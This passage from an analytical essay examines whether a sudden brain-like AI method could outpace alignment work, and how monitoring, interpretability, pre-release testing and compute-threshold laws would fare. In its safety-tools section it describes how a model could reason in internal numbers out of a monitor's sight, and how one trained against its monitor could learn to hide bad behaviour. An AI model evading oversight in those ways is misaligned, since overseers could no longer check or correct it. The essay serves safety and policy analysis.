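Byrnes guesses that this will happen in 5 to 25 years. He believes the second step but doesn't argue for it in the post, and his compute estimate relies on his own view of what the brain computes. If the estimate is right, existing data centres make the situation more dangerous. A thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²², and the compute xAI used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 25,000 runs of that size. Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, expects no comparable jump from a new paradigm.

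Byrnes expects this kind of AI to be harder to align as well. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that language models get much of their competence from imitating people, while a brain-like system would get all of its competent behaviour from reinforcement learning. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes such a system as roughly an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, where one part chooses actions and another judges how well things are going. It would not pick up human habits through imitation, so aligning it would depend more on getting the reward right.

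Critics reply that a poor version of the method would come first. Someone would probably get it working inefficiently on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, and that early system could automate much of AI research. Evolution also built the brain in small steps, which suggests that the brain's parts are useful separately. Byrnes answers that a partly finished system may be useful in some sense but only do things that language models can already do, so few people would notice it.

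Critics also expect developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier and its rise more gradual. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because a person who hears a baffling remark asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat the remark would only get in the way. But this argument only addresses one crude kind of imitation. Other kinds can help, as they did when Go programs became strong by learning from human games, before other programs learned without them.

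One safety researcher who debated Byrnes gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of his scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 leading processors goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group reaches it. The same researcher gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump, equal to at least two years of progress, happening before AI can fully automate AI research. These are personal guesses, but a 10% chance of such a jump justifies some preparation.

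The two views lead to different research. Shah's group wants aligned AI systems to help align their successors. Byrnes thinks this would fail with brain-like AI, because inventing superintelligence would be easier for any such system than helping with alignment. He wants researchers to develop alignment methods and safe testing procedures while the new method still looks irrelevant, and he studies the brain because it offers some clues about what the method will be like.

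### Safety tools that depend on the method

People can check a reasoning model by reading the steps it writes, or by having another program read them. This works partly because a transformer runs through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, for each token. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token, so a calculation that needs thousands of steps in sequence has to pass through the text.

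A different architecture could skip the text and feed its internal list of numbers straight back into the first layer. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. A list of 8,000 16-bit numbers can hold 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as much. The extra capacity could make the model better at reasoning, but a monitor would have no words to read. The recurrent layers in today's hybrids are less of a threat to monitoring because their designers keep the recurrence simple enough to compute in parallel, which limits how much step-by-step reasoning it can do internally.

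Shah and colleagues rely on the same limitation elsewhere in their plan. They leave aside the risk that a model's goals will drift as it reasons and forms new concepts, partly because reasoning powerful enough to cause this may require "significant architectural innovation". A single change of architecture could therefore remove a way of monitoring models and create a risk the plan does not directly address.

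Written reasoning can also become less useful without a change of architecture. DeepSeek, for example, had to give up a little performance to keep R1's answers readable. Shah's group warns that a model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model from the numbers inside it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested three of their tools, all developed for transformers, on the recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV:

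- Contrastive activation addition changes a model's behaviour. Researchers collect the model's internal numbers on examples that show a behaviour and on examples that show its opposite. They subtract one average from the other and add a multiple of the difference while the model is writing.
- The tuned lens translates the numbers at each layer into a guess about the next token, which shows how the prediction develops.
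- Probes look for the correct answer inside a model that someone has trained to give wrong answers in certain situations.

In symbols, the first tool replaces a layer's internal list of numbers h with

h + α(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the two averages and α sets the strength of the change.

Most of these techniques worked on the recurrent models, and some worked better when they used the compressed memory that a recurrent network carries from token to token. This is encouraging, but all three techniques need little more than a list of numbers at each layer, which almost any neural network has.

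Tools that trace particular computations depend more on the architecture. *MambaLRP* (2024) adapts a method that works backwards from a model's output and divides the credit for it among the inputs. The total credit must stay constant at every layer, so the researchers had to tailor the method to Mamba. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews attempts to find circuits, small groups of components that carry out a task together. Circuit analysis began with convolutional networks, but circuit descriptions made for transformers do not carry over directly to them. For Mamba and RWKV, researchers still have to work out how the memory stores information and how to trace causes through its updates.

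Even mixture of experts, which is already common, makes circuits harder to find because the network uses different parts for different tokens. When a layer uses 6 of 128 experts for each token, as in Nemotron 3 Nano, that layer alone has about 5.4 billion possible combinations.

Continual learning would make tests before release less reliable. Under DeepMind's plan, a company checks whether a model has a dangerous ability, and a model without it needs no special protection. But Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later. The company would have to repeat its tests for as long as people used the system.

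Safety tools that treat the model as a black box should be the most likely to keep working after a change of method. A company can limit which files and programs an AI system can reach, or check its actions before they take effect, without knowing its architecture. These controls protect people only if the developer has them in place before the system becomes dangerous, which is much harder if there is as little warning as Byrnes expects.

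### Why laws count training operations

Several laws use training compute to single out the most capable models. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

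A developer can estimate compute before training begins. If 20,000 processors each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Test scores are available only after training, and a developer can influence them by choosing the tests or by changing how close the model comes to its full ability on them. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts most universities and small companies.

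Better methods weaken the link between training compute and what a model can do. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If they cut it tenfold a year, the same drop will take one year. Epoch AI attributes a roughly tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning techniques, which equals the gap between the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds.

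Both laws count reinforcement learning as part of training, but neither counts the compute a model uses to answer. A customer can get better results by letting the same model work 100 times longer on a problem, without changing the model's legal status. Better software around a model, called a harness, can have a similar effect, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Defenders of thresholds can accept all this and still support compute as a first filter. Regulators would use the threshold to choose which models to examine, then use tests to judge how dangerous those models are. The AI Act works partly in this way. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as test results or number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold as methods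 improve. In California, a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

This defence is convincing as long as the most capable models also need the largest training runs. A filter that flags some harmless models takes up their developers' time and money, but a dangerous model it misses may get no scrutiny. DeepMind's plan has a similar weakness, because Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities will first appear in leading models from a few large developers. If those abilities came instead from combining several parts that anyone could reproduce, restricting access to one part would not help.

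A compute threshold would not cover the system in Byrnes's scenario. A training run of 2 × 10²² operations is 1/500 of the European threshold and 1/5,000 of the Californian one, and would cost roughly $13,000 at 2025 prices. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system once the method was known, so he thinks tracking large data centres would help only slightly. A threshold low enough to include these runs would also cover much ordinary research. Regulators would do better to keep the threshold for large models and watch separately for small systems with unexpected abilities, though someone would have to notice and report those systems in time.
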